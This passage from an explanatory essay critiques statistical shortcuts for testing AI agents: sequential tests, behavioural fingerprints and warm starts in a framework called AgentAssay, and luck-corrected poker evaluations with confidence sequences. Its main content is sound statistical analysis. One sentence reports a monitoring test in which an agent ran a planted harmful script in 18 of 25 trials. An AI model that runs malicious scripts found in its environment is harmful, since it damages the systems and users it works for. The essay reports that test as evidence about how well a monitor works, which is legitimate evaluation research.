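Suppose the target pass rate is 0.85 and the agent passes 90% of its trials. The interval runs from 0.79 to 0.96 after 50 trials and from 0.83 to 0.94 after 100, so both verdicts are inconclusive. The lower end doesn't exceed the target until about 200 trials, when it reaches 0.851. An agent whose true pass rate equals the target almost never passes, however long the test. This standard is stricter than Wald's, which passes an agent once the evidence favours the target strongly enough over a lower threshold.

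Comparing two versions requires a different rule. AgentAssay first computes a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a drop at least this large if nothing had changed, and then decides:

- fail, if the p-value is below α and the observed drop is at least δ
- pass, if the p-value is at least α and the test has enough trials for power 1 − β
- inconclusive, in all other cases

Requiring an observed drop of at least δ keeps developers from rejecting a version over a drop that is real but too small to matter. It also makes the test less powerful than stated. If the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop will be below δ about half the time, so the version will fail at most about half the time, no matter how many trials the developers run. In the proof, Bhardwaj gives the chance of meeting this requirement as one half but still concludes that both requirements hold together at least 90% of the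 time, which is impossible.

For a drop from 0.90 to 0.80, with 215 trials of each version, the new version fails about 50% of the time, gets an inconclusive verdict about 40% of the time and passes 10% of the time. The drop has to reach about 15 points before the new version fails 90% of the time. The false alarm rate also falls well below 5%, so the rule works like a conservative test for a larger drop than the developers asked about. Removing the second requirement would restore the intended power.

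A suite of many tasks needs even more trials per task. AgentAssay fails the suite if any task fails. If 50 tasks are each tested at the 5% level, an unchanged agent would fail at least one task 92% of the time. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole suite at 5%, Bhardwaj applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of the 50 p-values with 0.05/50 = 0.001. Detecting a drop in a single task then takes about 480 trials per version instead of 215.

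The release procedure also collects trials with an SPRT but then computes the p-value as if the number of trials had been fixed in advance, so early stopping can distort the result. For routine checks, Bhardwaj recommends a cap of 30 trials per task, saying this is enough to detect drops of 0.15 or more. For a drop of 0.15 from a known target of 0.90, the formulas give 49 trials for a fixed-sample test and an average of 26 to 28 for an SPRT, so many SPRTs would reach the cap without a decision.

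### An example that does not follow from its formulas

Bhardwaj illustrates the sequential test with the case of 0.90 against 0.80, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10. In this example, a fixed-sample test would need 109 trials. An SPRT would need 52 if the agent is fine, a saving of 52%, or 34 if it has regressed, a saving of 69%.

The formula offered for the fixed-sample test is

n = (1.960 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

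With p = 0.90, this comes to 190 trials, not the printed 109. The factor of 2 is for comparing two measured versions, so 190 is too many for a test against a known target, which needs 102. Removing the 2, using 1.645 instead of 1.960 and setting p to the midpoint, 0.85, gives 109.

The paper uses Wald's approximations for the SPRT. These give about 54 trials in both cases, so the larger saving for a regressed agent is also an error.

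### Comparing how the runs went

A pass or a failure gives very little information about a run that may involve dozens of steps. AgentAssay therefore condenses the log of each run into a *behavioural fingerprint* of 14 numbers that describe which tools the agent called, what kinds of action it took, how many steps it needed, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and what the run cost.

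AgentAssay then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions with Hotelling's T² test, which extends the ordinary t-test to several measurements at once:

T² = [n_b × n_c / (n_b + n_c)] × (f_b − f_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f_b − f_c)

Here f_b and f_c are the average fingerprints of the old version (the baseline) and the new one (the candidate), and n_b and n_c are the numbers of runs of each. S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies between runs and which features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse expresses the differences in units of normal variation and keeps closely related features, such as steps and cost, from counting twice.

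Before the test, AgentAssay reduces the fingerprint to the few combinations of features that account for 95% of the variation. Bhardwaj's preliminary experiments found three to eight of these. With five combinations and 20 runs of each version, a test at the 5% level reports a change when T² exceeds 13.9, meaning the two averages are more than about 1.2 standard deviations apart.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) provides independent evidence that behaviour is informative. It compares ten agents and finds that their habits are distinctive enough to identify them. Some habits are also associated with failure. When the model DeepSeek-V3 ran in a scaffold called Moatless, 43% of its runs contained five or more edits in a row. Of those runs, 80% failed, compared with 59% of runs without such a streak.

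If an update to this agent raised the share of runs with long edit streaks from 43% to 63% and left the two failure rates unchanged, the pass rate would fall by only four points, from about 32% to 28%. Detecting that drop from passes and failures would take about 2,000 trials per version. A fingerprint test could detect the change in editing behavior with 103, about a twentieth as many.

This reasoning assumes that the failure rates stay the same. The new version may make more edits in a row because it now works in smaller steps, and succeed just as often. Only pass/fail results can show whether it does. The T² test checks whether the average fingerprints are equal, so it can't distinguish improvements or harmless changes from regressions. For example, a version that skips a useless tool call looks as different from its predecessor as one that skips an essential call.

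A regression can also leave the fingerprint unchanged. A coding agent may open the same files, make the same number of edits and write an answer of the same length, but put the wrong condition in one line. Bhardwaj argues that fingerprints never need more runs than pass rates as long as behaviour also shifts noticeably, but the proof assumes that the pass rate is one component of the fingerprint. The paper's definition of the fingerprint omits the pass rate, although *Token-Efficient Testing* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a page of the project's documentation, lists success or failure among the features.

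Including the pass rate in the fingerprint would only partly solve the problem. If only the pass rate changes, the test still has to allow for chance differences in the other dimensions. With large samples, a T² test in five dimensions then needs nearly twice as many runs as a one-sided test of the pass rate alone. Fingerprints save trials when an update changes behaviour much more than it changes the pass rate, but developers don't know beforehand whether it will.

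### Trial counts from a calibration sample

An agent that behaves almost identically in every run should need fewer trials than an erratic one. AgentAssay measures this in a calibration sample, typically of five to ten runs, and computes

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × σ² / Δ² + (d + 1)/2

where σ² is the variance of the fingerprints, Δ is the smallest separation to detect and d is the number of dimensions. For a stable agent Bhardwaj uses σ² = 0.05, Δ = 0.5 and d = 5, which gives five trials.

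The recommendation for stable agents is still 15 to 25 trials because the algorithm adds two safeguards. It raises any estimate below k + 5 trials to k + 5, where k is the size of the calibration sample, and then multiplies the result by 1 + √(2/k). The minimum is therefore 22 trials for k = 10 (15 × 1.45, rounded up) and 17 for k = 5. The number 17 also appears in the sample code on the April project page, where Bhardwaj compares it with 100 trials to get a saving of 83%.

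These minimums hide an error in the formula. Δ is already a distance in standard deviations, so multiplying by σ² counts the agent's variability twice. Bhardwaj's formula for the T² test itself has no σ² in it:

n = (d + 1) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ² + (d + 1)/2

For the same Δ and d, it gives 209 runs, while a standard power calculation gives about 130 per version. Both are far more than five, or even 22.

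Bhardwaj also concedes that calibration weakens the error guarantees. The guarantee becomes that both error rates stay within 1.5 times their stated values (7.5% and 15% in the usual case), provided that the estimated variance is within 30% of the true one. Bhardwaj puts the chance of an estimate that close at 95% or more with ten calibration runs. But under the chi-squared distribution used in the proof, the chance is only about one half, and a 95% interval for the true variance runs from about 0.5 to 3.3 times the estimate. The real error rates could therefore exceed even the relaxed limits.

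### What stored runs can and cannot replace

Teams often keep logs of their agents' work in production, and AgentAssay can check these logs without running the agent again. It can search them for broken rules, such as an agent issuing a refund without checking the order, and list which tools the agent has used. It can also check pairs of related runs for consistency, for instance whether an agent gives the same facts when its documents arrive in a different order.

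A regression test has to run the new version, because no log of the old version contains the new version's behaviour. Bhardwaj's theorem on stored runs includes this limit and allows only the baseline to come from storage. In the project's documentation, Bhardwaj estimates that reusing stored runs halves the cost of a regression test for 20 tasks, from $40–80 to $20–40, and saves 30% to 40% across a whole programme of tests.

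A large archive of old runs can cut the number of new trials by more than half. Detecting a drop in pass rate from 0.90 to 0.80 takes 430 trials if both versions are measured afresh. If 500 comparable runs of the old version already exist, it takes about 120 new trials, and with 1,000 stored runs it takes about 110. The number cannot fall below 102, which is the number required when the old pass rate is known exactly.

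The stored runs, however, must use the same mix of tasks, the same judge and the same underlying model as the new runs. A developer may not know when the model changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models, every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. If the model changed after the old runs were stored, a drop in the pass rate may be unrelated to the developer's update. Running a few dozen trials of the old version alongside the new one would catch a large shift caused by a model change, but not a small one.

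### A head start from earlier results

AgentAssay's *warm start* goes further and lets old results count towards the verdict on the new version. An ordinary SPRT begins with a running total of zero. The warm-started test begins at

earlier passes × ln(p₁/p₀) + earlier failures × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

where p₀ is the target and p₁ the lower threshold. Bhardwaj writes this as a ratio of two Beta densities, but the constants cancel and leave the expression above. It is simply the total that an SPRT would have reached on the earlier trials. The new version thus inherits the old version's record as if it had earned it.

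With the thresholds at 0.90 and 0.80, each trial the old version passed adds −0.118 to the test's starting value. If it passed 20 out of 20, the test starts at −2.36, which is already past the −2.25 boundary for a pass, so the new version is approved without being run.

The test is also unreliable when the old version's record is less than perfect. Suppose the old version passed 19 of 20 trials, which puts the start at −1.54. Six passes in a row are then enough for approval. By Wald's approximation, the test would approve a new version whose pass rate has fallen to 0.80 about half the time, although the nominal miss rate is 10%.

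Bhardwaj guarantees the error rates only if the earlier results come from the same version or from one whose pass rate differs by no more than δ/2. But developers run the test to find out whether the pass rate has fallen by δ. If the condition fails, Bhardwaj's bound allows the false-alarm rate to grow by a factor of up to e raised to the size of the head start. In the worst case Bhardwaj gives for 20 earlier trials, the rate rises from 5% to 37%. For ten earlier trials and small changes, Bhardwaj expects a factor of at most 1.5. The miss rate can grow in the same way, and this is the greater danger in practice because an agent already in use usually has a good record.

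Continuing an interrupted test of an unchanged version is harmless, because the earlier trials were run on that same version. In the documentation, however, Bhardwaj also recommends warm starts for minor changes to an agent, and estimates that they save 50% to 80% of the trials. Developers may be tempted to assume that such changes broke nothing.

Combining the techniques compounds their weaknesses as well as their savings. In the paper's example, a customer-support agent has 50 tasks, and testing each one 100 times would cost $750. The combined system costs $11.10, about 68 times less. It uses stored runs for 35 of the tasks and tests each of the other 15 with four runs of the actual agent and 14 runs of a cheaper model. Bhardwaj says the test keeps α = 0.05 and β = 0.10. But an agent with a pass rate of 0.80 passes all four trials 41% of the time, so nearly all the evidence would have to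 come from old versions and a different model. The general claim of 5 to 20 times lower cost likewise comes from multiplying assumed ranges for the individual techniques.

### Experiment E7

The main evidence for AgentAssay is an experiment that Bhardwaj calls E7. It compares five ways of checking for a regression, all described as having α = 0.05 and β = 0.10. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3 and Llama-4-Maverick, and the three scenarios were online shopping, customer support and writing code. The experiment used ten of the twelve possible pairs of model and scenario. With 25 repetitions per pair, there were 250 checks for each approach and 1,250 across all five.

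| Approach | Mean trials per check | Mean cost per check | Saving | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sample test | 100 | $0.287 | – | 0.00 |
| SPRT | 22 | $0.064 | 77.6% | 0.00 |
| SPRT and fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 79.5% | 0.86 |
| The same, with calibrated trial counts | 20.3 | $0.058 | 79.7% | 0.86 |
| Full system, with stored runs | 0 | $0 | 100% | 0.94 |

Bhardwaj concludes that the SPRT cuts the number of trials by 78% with the same guarantees, and notes that the savings were consistent, at 77.7% for shopping, 77.5% for customer support and 78.2% for code. Bhardwaj also concludes that fingerprints detect subtle changes in behaviour that tests of the pass rate miss completely, and that the full system detects nearly all of these changes for free.

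Every agent passed every trial. The paper mentions this to explain why the first two approaches have a power of zero. The pass rate had not dropped, and Bhardwaj did not introduce a drop, so they had nothing to find. Both approaches were right to report no drop, but the zeros don't measure how well they would have detected a real one.

### Why the SPRT stopped at 22

If every trial passes, an SPRT always has the same length, because each pass moves the total by ln(p₁/p₀) and the test ends when the total reaches −2.25. The reported length is 22 ± 0 trials, as expected if no trial ever failed. The near-identical savings across models and scenarios follow from the same arithmetic.

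The description of E7 gives neither the target nor δ, but the length narrows them down. For δ = 0.10, an unbroken run of passes ends the test after these numbers of trials:

| Target | Trials until the SPRT passes the agent |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 18 |
| 0.90 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 21 |
| 0.984 or higher | 22 |

The targets of 0.85 and 0.90 in the paper's worked examples would have produced shorter tests, so the software probably used the old version's observed pass rate of 100%, or a value just below it, as the target.

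If the target is 1, a single failure shows that the agent has missed it, so the SPRT fails the agent if any of 22 trials fails. An agent with a pass rate of 0.90 passes all 22 with probability 0.9²², or 9.8%, just under the permitted miss rate of 10%. With 21 trials, the probability would be 10.9%. A fixed-sample test that allows no failures therefore also needs 22 trials, and the SPRT saves no trials when the agent keeps passing.

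The reported 78% reduction comes from comparing 22 trials with 100. At these error rates, detecting a drop in the pass rate from 1 to 0.90 doesn't require 100 trials. A test that allows no failures in 100 trials would detect a smaller drop, to about 0.977, with the same miss rate. So the baseline either used more than four times as many trials as needed or tested for a smaller drop.

### Detection without a known change

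Bhardwaj attributes the 86% in the fingerprint rows to subtle changes in behaviour. But the paper describes no difference between the old and new versions in E7, whether in the model, the prompt or the tools. If the two sets of runs came from the same agent, every reported change is a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then be expected to report a change in 12 or 13 of the 250 checks, but this one reported about 215.

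The versions may have had a real but unreported difference, such as an update at a model provider, but it would have had to be large. With 20 runs of each version and five dimensions, a valid T² test detects a change 86% of the time only if the true average fingerprints differ by about 1.3 standard deviations. Without a known change, the 86% could be power, a false-alarm rate or a mixture of the two.

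The repetitions were not independent either, although the paper describes them that way. The fixed-sample approach alone would need 25,000 trials for its 250 checks of 100 trials each. The whole project ran only 7,605 trials, and 5,250 of those belong to earlier experiments, which leaves 2,355 for E7. The 25 repetitions for each pair must therefore have reused the same runs. One unusual batch of runs would then affect many of the checks, so the effective sample is closer to ten pairs than to 250 checks.

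The last row of the table, with no trials and a power of 0.94, conflicts most directly with the paper's own theorem. A regression test can need no trials only if someone has already run the new version and those runs are not counted. The fixed-sample test and the SPRT could then have used those runs too. The accompanying text also gives the power as 0.98 in one place and 0.94 in another.

### Tiny runs, large ambitions

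Bhardwaj motivates AgentAssay with agents that cost $5 to $15 per run. In the experiments that describe the agents' behaviour, the models wrote an average of 106 to 561 tokens per trial, and the most expensive model cost a third of a cent per trial, about 1/1,500 of the cost of a $5 run.

A reply of 106 tokens is a few sentences long, which leaves little room for the chains of tool calls, errors and recoveries that fingerprints are meant to capture. Longer runs might contain more behavior to capture, but they might also vary so much that a change is harder to detect. Bhardwaj lists agents that take hundreds of steps among the cases the experiments do not cover.

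The tasks were also too easy to reveal much about pass rates. E7 contains no agent that passes only 80% or 90% of its trials. Such an agent produces a mixture of passes and failures, which makes sequential tests longer and less predictable.

### Tests with a known answer

The most useful missing check needs no new runs. A tester can divide the stored runs of one unchanged version into two groups, compare their fingerprints and count how often the test reports a change, which should be about 5% of the time. Groups from different days are better than random halves of one batch because they also reflect changes in the provider's hardware and software, which would affect a real comparison.

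Measuring power then requires a known change. AgentAssay can already make one by deleting an instruction from a prompt, removing a tool, shortening the context or substituting a weaker model. Running each altered version tens or hundreds of times would show how far its pass rate had fallen. The tester could then see how often the fingerprint test detects a harmful change and how often it flags a harmless one, such as replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation for a conference version of the paper.

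Researchers on related problems have done this kind of check. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces B3IT, which watches for unannounced changes in a provider's model. The paper tests B3IT on models with known alterations before reporting that it costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method with the same access. In *AgentSpy* (2026), which monitors agents for malicious behaviour, one test plants a harmful script that leaves a file behind if the agent runs it. The file showed that the agent had run the script in 18 of 25 trials. In the other seven, a small sample, any alarm would certainly have been false, and the monitor raised none.

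Cheaper methods for testing agents often lack such evidence. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) estimates a changing agent's full benchmark score from part of a run, and measures how close the estimate is and whether it ranks versions correctly. It leaves measuring missed regressions and false alarms to future work. An estimate that is close on average can still lead to the wrong decision when a version is near the release threshold.

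For now, a sensible use of fingerprints is to choose which tasks to examine more closely. If an update sharply changes the agent's behaviour on five tasks out of 50, a developer can read some of those runs and run more trials on those tasks. The release decision should still be based on passes and failures from a random sample of all the tasks, because the agent may follow its usual steps on one of the other 45 and still get the wrong answer. Reusing stored runs of the old version can save tokens when comparing the two versions, but the new version needs enough fresh trials.

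## Poker agents: removing luck from the score and stopping when the result is clear

AgentAssay's fingerprints draw extra evidence from each run, but they can't show whether a change is an improvement. Poker researchers can get more evidence from each game by estimating how lucky a player was and subtracting that luck from the score, which provably leaves the player's average score unchanged. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), short for "action-informed value assessment tool", introduced this method. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) combines it with confidence intervals that a tester can watch continuously, and reports that this cuts the number of games needed by a factor of 74.

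### What luck costs

The game is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players each hold two private cards, share up to five public ones and bet in several rounds. One deal played to its end is a *hand*, which corresponds to a trial. Players measure winnings in multiples of the *big blind*, the larger of the two forced bets that open every hand.

Luck affects the result of a single poker hand far more than skill does. A strong professional wins about 0.05 big blinds per hand, but the standard deviation of one hand's result was about 13 big blinds in experiments by Burch and colleagues. Measuring a win rate to within ±0.05 with an ordinary 95% interval therefore takes (1.96 × 13 / 0.05)², or about 260,000 hands. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin in poker, yet the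 result was on the edge of statistical significance.

Each hand is expensive when a language model plays it. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), which describes a scaffold that supplies a model with expert poker advice, reports a cost of about $0.30 per hand for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting and $0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. At those prices, 260,000 hands would cost about $78,000 with GPT-5.5 and $18,000 with either Claude model.

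In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each of 14 language models play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program. The cost ranged from $3 for the smallest model to $1,915 for GPT-5.4 with extra-high reasoning. Raw winnings over only 5,000 hands are a poor measure of skill.

### Subtracting luck whose average is known

Consider a much simpler card game. Before each round the dealer gives the player a high card or a low card, with equal probability. The tester estimates that a high card is worth 10 chips to the player and a low card costs 10. After four rounds the results are:

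| Round | Card | Chips won | Estimated luck | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | +13 | +10 | +3 |
| 2 | high | +11 | +10 | +1 |
| 3 | high | +12 | +10 | +2 |
| 4 | low | −8 | −10 | +2 |
| Average | | +7 | +5 | +2 |

The raw average of 7 chips mostly reflects being dealt three high cards out of four. Subtracting the estimated luck leaves an average of 2 chips and much less variation between rounds.

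The estimated luck is a *control variate*, a quantity that is correlated with the result and whose average is known in advance. Here that average is zero, because high and low cards are equally likely, so subtracting the estimate can't bias the score, even if the estimate is poor. If the tester had valued a card at 6 chips instead of 10, the correction would still average zero over many rounds, but it would remove less of the noise.

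How much noise a control variate can remove depends on its correlation with the result, r. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the standard formula for a control variate scaled as well as possible:

remaining variance = (1 − r²) × original variance

The number of trials needed for a given precision falls in the same proportion. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the trials, and a correlation of 0.7 saves about half. Cutting the number of trials tenfold requires a correlation of 0.95.

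### The AIVAT correction

A poker hand contains many lucky or unlucky events, so AIVAT makes a separate correction for each. It needs a *value function*, a predictor of how many chips the player will eventually win from a given position. The corrected score is

chips won + sum over events of (average predicted value before the event − predicted value after it)

where the average runs over everything that could have happened, weighted by its probability. Suppose one card is still to come. The value function predicts a win of 6 big blinds if it is a heart, which has a 20% chance, and a loss of 1 otherwise. The average is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. If a heart comes, the correction is 0.4 − 6 = −5.6, and if not, it is 0.4 + 1 = +1.4. Over many such deals these cancel exactly, since 0.2 × 5.6 equals 0.8 × 1.4.

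The players' choices also add luck, because good poker players randomise, for instance by bluffing with a certain hand 30% of the time. AIVAT can correct for a player's choices as it does for cards if the tester knows that player's probabilities, even if the other players' strategies are unknown. It also averages over all the cards that player could have held while acting the same way, instead of using only the cards the player actually held.

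These additions account for most of the reduction in hands needed. In hold'em games between two computer programs, correcting only for the dealt cards reduced the standard deviation by 18%, which cut the number of hands needed by a third. Also averaging over possible private cards brought the reduction in standard deviation to 39%. The full method reached 68%, which cut the number of hands needed by a factor of ten.

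On the GTO Wizard benchmark, the known player is GTO Wizard AI. GPT-5.4 won 29.05 big blinds per 100 hands against it. Averaging over the cards GTO Wizard AI could have held lowers that to 5.52. Subtracting 9.59 for lucky deals and 13.77 for choices by GTO Wizard AI that happened to favor GPT-5.4 gives −17.84, with a standard error of 3.71. Claude Opus 4.6 also won chips, but its corrected score was about −20. The corrected scores are far more believable, because GTO Wizard AI plays close to an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average.

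The size of the saving depends on the value function. Burch and colleagues took theirs from a heavily simplified version of hold'em in which most card situations were indistinguishable. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that the same technique worked even better with DeepStack, a stronger program. Provost and colleagues still quote the tenfold saving for their benchmark, but Li, Chen and Huang found a larger one in data from the same platform. Their 15 runs, each with a different combination of agent and settings, contain 71,439 hands with both a raw and a corrected score. The correction reduced the variance by a factor of 24 to 86, with a median of 54.

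### No hand may influence its own correction

The proof that the correction averages zero assumes the value function is fixed before the cards are dealt. In the four-round example, a tester who chooses the value of a card after seeing the results can get almost any answer. A value of zero gives an average win of 7 chips, and a value of 20 gives an average loss of 3.

Kim and Sandholm trained the value function on the same 10,000 hands it was supposed to correct, which the program Pluribus had played against professionals. When they trained it to minimise the variance, every player appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. They then trained separate functions to make each player look like a winner or a loser, and succeeded both ways for all 14 players, with every p-value below 10⁻⁶³.

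Their remedy is to freeze the value function before seeing the evaluation data. Li, Chen and Huang relax this slightly by updating it during the test. For example, the function that corrects hand 100 may be fitted only to hands 1 to 99. The tester must also decide, before seeing an event's outcome, whether to correct for it. Under these rules, each correction still averages zero, given everything known before the hand.

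They tested this kind of learning in Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough for exact calculation. Their initial value function assumed that the opponent acted at random. With that function unchanged, a typical test took 3,078 hands to reach a precision of ±0.1 chips. Updating the function to fit the opponent's play in past hands reduced this to 2,280 hands, about 62% of the reduction possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent, which brought the test down to 1,786 hands.

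Li, Chen and Huang recommend publishing every corrected score up to the stopping point, the stopping rule and all settings, so that others can check an early stop. Anyone can then recompute the interval. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the value function was tuned afterwards, so a tester should also deposit a dated copy of it before play begins.

Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the value function's predictions are uncertain. This lowers the standard error from 88 thousandths of a big blind per hand in the raw results to 75, so the same precision takes 27% fewer hands. They report a saving of 43%, but that compares the weighted scores with their unweighted ones, which were noisier than the raw results. The weighting can also introduce bias.

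### Intervals that a tester can watch

A *confidence sequence* makes it safe to stop at the first favourable result, which removing luck alone does not. It gives an interval after every hand, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true average at once. The tester can therefore look as often as they like and stop for any reason. Such a procedure is called *anytime-valid*.

AV-AIVAT reports two such sequences. The one intended for everyday use comes from Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*. After t hands, it extends on each side of the average score by

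s × √[ 2(tρ² + 1) / (t²ρ²) × ln( √(tρ² + 1) / α ) ]

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores so far, and ρ is a constant, chosen beforehand, that sets the number of hands at which the interval is tightest. This sequence is *asymptotic*. As the hands accumulate, its width approaches that of a sequence with an exact guarantee, but it has no guarantee for a particular small sample, even if the first look comes after 30 hands. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) likewise warns against confusing asymptotic sequences with exact ones that merely start late.

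The other sequence is exact at every sample size. It is a version of the *empirical-Bernstein* sequence from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). To use it, the tester must know a bound B such that no corrected score can ever lie outside −B to B. The method rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and gives each hand a weight, or "bet", based on the earlier hands. The distance from the centre of the interval to either end is then

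[ ln(2/α) + a term for the observed variation ] / sum of the weights

No weight may exceed ½, so the sum is at most t/2. Even if the scores did not vary at all, the distance could not be less than 2 ln(2/α)/t on the rescaled range. Converting back to the original range, which is 2B wide, gives a floor of

4B × ln(2/α) / t

The floor depends on the most extreme score that could occur, not on how much the scores actually vary.

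### Why the saving is 74-fold or 1.37-fold

Li, Chen and Huang shuffled the hands of each run into 200 random orders and recorded when each confidence sequence first reached a precision of ±1 big blind per hand. The median run needed 74 times as many hands for raw scores as for corrected ones with the asymptotic sequence, but only 1.37 times as many with the exact sequence.

The width floor explains the small number. Players start each hand with 200 big blinds, so B = 200. At α = 0.05 the floor is 4 × 200 × 3.69 / t, or 2,951/t. No stream of scores can reach ±1 in fewer than 2,951 hands, however little luck is left in it. The raw scores needed only somewhat more than that, so the corrected ones could not finish much sooner.

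Even the 1.37 isn't guaranteed for corrected scores. A player can't lose more than 200 big blinds in a hand, but the corrections add up as the hand is played and could in principle push the score beyond that. The largest corrected score in the data was about 154, but that doesn't prove that corrected scores can't exceed 200.

In Leduc hold'em, raw scores can't exceed 13 chips, but Li, Chen and Huang proved only that corrected scores stay within 117, which raises the minimum sample size ninefold. Their rule of thumb implies that, at a precision of ±0.5 chips, the correction makes exact certification about four times slower, even though it reduces the variance eightfold. At ±0.1 chips, the correction makes certification only about 1.3 times faster.

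The 74-fold saving needs more explanation, because it exceeds the 54-fold reduction in variance that is supposed to produce it. Li, Chen and Huang say only that a ratio of stopping times need not equal a ratio of variances. With their settings, the saving should be smaller than the reduction in variance, because they tuned the sequence to be tightest at 1,000 hands, which makes it relatively wide for the short tests that corrected scores allow. Putting a 54-fold reduction into the formula gives a saving of roughly 25- to 35-fold. The saving was smaller than the reduction in variance in Leduc hold'em, where an eightfold reduction gave a 5.3-fold saving at ±0.5 chips.

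The excess probably occurred because the corrected hold'em tests stopped too soon. None of the raw streams reached ±0.5 big blinds within the 4,028 to 5,000 hands available, so their standard deviation must have been above 10. Dividing the variance by 54 leaves a corrected standard deviation of at least 1.4, which by the formula requires about 120 hands to reach ±0.5, but the median in the experiment was 56.5. Most poker hands end with little money at stake, and a few large ones produce much of the variance. A short sample often contains none of the large hands, so the measured standard deviation is too low and the interval too narrow.

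The error rates also support this. Li, Chen and Huang shifted each run's scores to average zero and drew new runs from them at random. The asymptotic sequence on corrected scores wrongly excluded zero in 12.4% of these new runs, averaged over the 15 original runs, instead of the stated 5%. In Leduc hold'em, where scores can't be so extreme, it excluded the true value in only 2.3% of cases. Waiting longer before allowing the first stop would probably reduce these errors in hold'em, but it would also reduce the saving.

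A precision of ±1 big blind is also too coarse for most purposes. In the benchmark by Provost and colleagues, the best model lost 0.16 big blinds per hand and a program that folds whenever possible lost 0.65, a difference too small to detect with an interval of ±1.

Comparing good agents takes far more hands, even after the correction. With the advice from *PokerSkill*, GPT-5.5 lost 0.057 big blinds per hand and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.080, with standard errors of 0.021 and 0.029 after at least 5,000 hands each. A fixed-sample test with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10 would need about 104,000 hands from each agent to detect a true difference of 0.023 big blinds per hand, and would cost about $38,000 in total. Raw scores have 54 times the variance, so the same test would cost about $2 million without the correction.

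### A leaderboard that stops at the first good result

Li, Chen and Huang also simulated a leaderboard whose entrants can stop whenever they like. They shifted the corrected scores of all 15 runs to average zero and pooled them, so that no entrant had a real advantage or disadvantage. Each of 2,000 simulated entrants drew up to 5,000 hands from the pool. The entrant computed an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th on, and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero.

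Of the 2,000 entrants, 1,227 (61%) reported a difference that did not exist, and half of those had stopped by hand 59. With a limit of 1,000 hands, 51% of entrants still reported a difference, so most of the false reports came early.

When the researchers computed the asymptotic confidence sequence at the same stopping points, it contained zero in all but one of the 1,227 cases. That result overstates the sequence's reliability, because a different rule had chosen those stopping points. When the entrants used the sequence itself to decide when to stop, 10.4% reported a false difference, about twice the stated rate.

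When the researchers added a true advantage of 0.2 big blinds per hand, the sequence detected it in every run, typically after 173 hands. It detected an advantage of 0.1 in 81% of runs within 5,000 hands. Because the sequence had an inflated false-alarm rate, a properly calibrated one would need more hands. The exact sequence would not help, because with B = 200 its interval is still at least ±0.59 after 5,000 hands.

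### The price of being allowed to look

Keeping an interval valid at every possible stopping point makes it wider. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, while the asymptotic confidence sequence extends 3.03 at its best tuning. Because width shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, the sequence needs 2.4 times as many hands to reach the same width.

The best tuning applies at only one sample size, which the tester has to guess. For the settings in AV-AIVAT, the formula gives these prices:

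| Hands when the sequence reaches the required width | Multiple of the hands an ordinary interval needs |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 |

A tester who expects to need between 100 and 1,000 hands should tune the confidence sequence for the lower end, because guessing too high is much worse than guessing too low. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) describes a sequence that stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. Making up for twice the width would take four times as many hands.

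The 74-fold saving therefore comes from noise reduction. Li, Chen and Huang use the same kind of confidence sequence for corrected and raw scores, so both need extra hands to allow early stopping. Compared with an ordinary fixed-sample interval on raw scores, a 54-fold reduction in variance with a well-tuned sequence cuts the number of hands by a factor of 54/2.4, or about 23. A tester who corrects the scores but fixes the number of hands in advance saves the full factor of 54.

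Checking results as they arrive reduces the sample needed when the tester only wants to know which agent is better and the margin turns out to be large. Suppose a fixed-sample test has a two-sided 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power to detect the smallest difference of interest, and a sequential test is tuned to stop at about the same sample size. If the true margin equals that difference, half of the sequential tests will finish within about 88% of the fixed sample, though others will take much longer. If the margin is twice as large, half will finish within about a quarter of the fixed sample. Wald's test needs an even smaller sample when the developers can name two specific pass rates, because it only has to choose between them.

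### What a coding or web agent would need

AIVAT works so well in poker because the tester knows the probability of every card and of every choice by one player, and has a good predictor of the final score. Li, Chen and Huang say their approach applies wherever the tester can verify that the correction averages zero. But all their evidence comes from two-player poker, and all the hold'em data comes from one platform.

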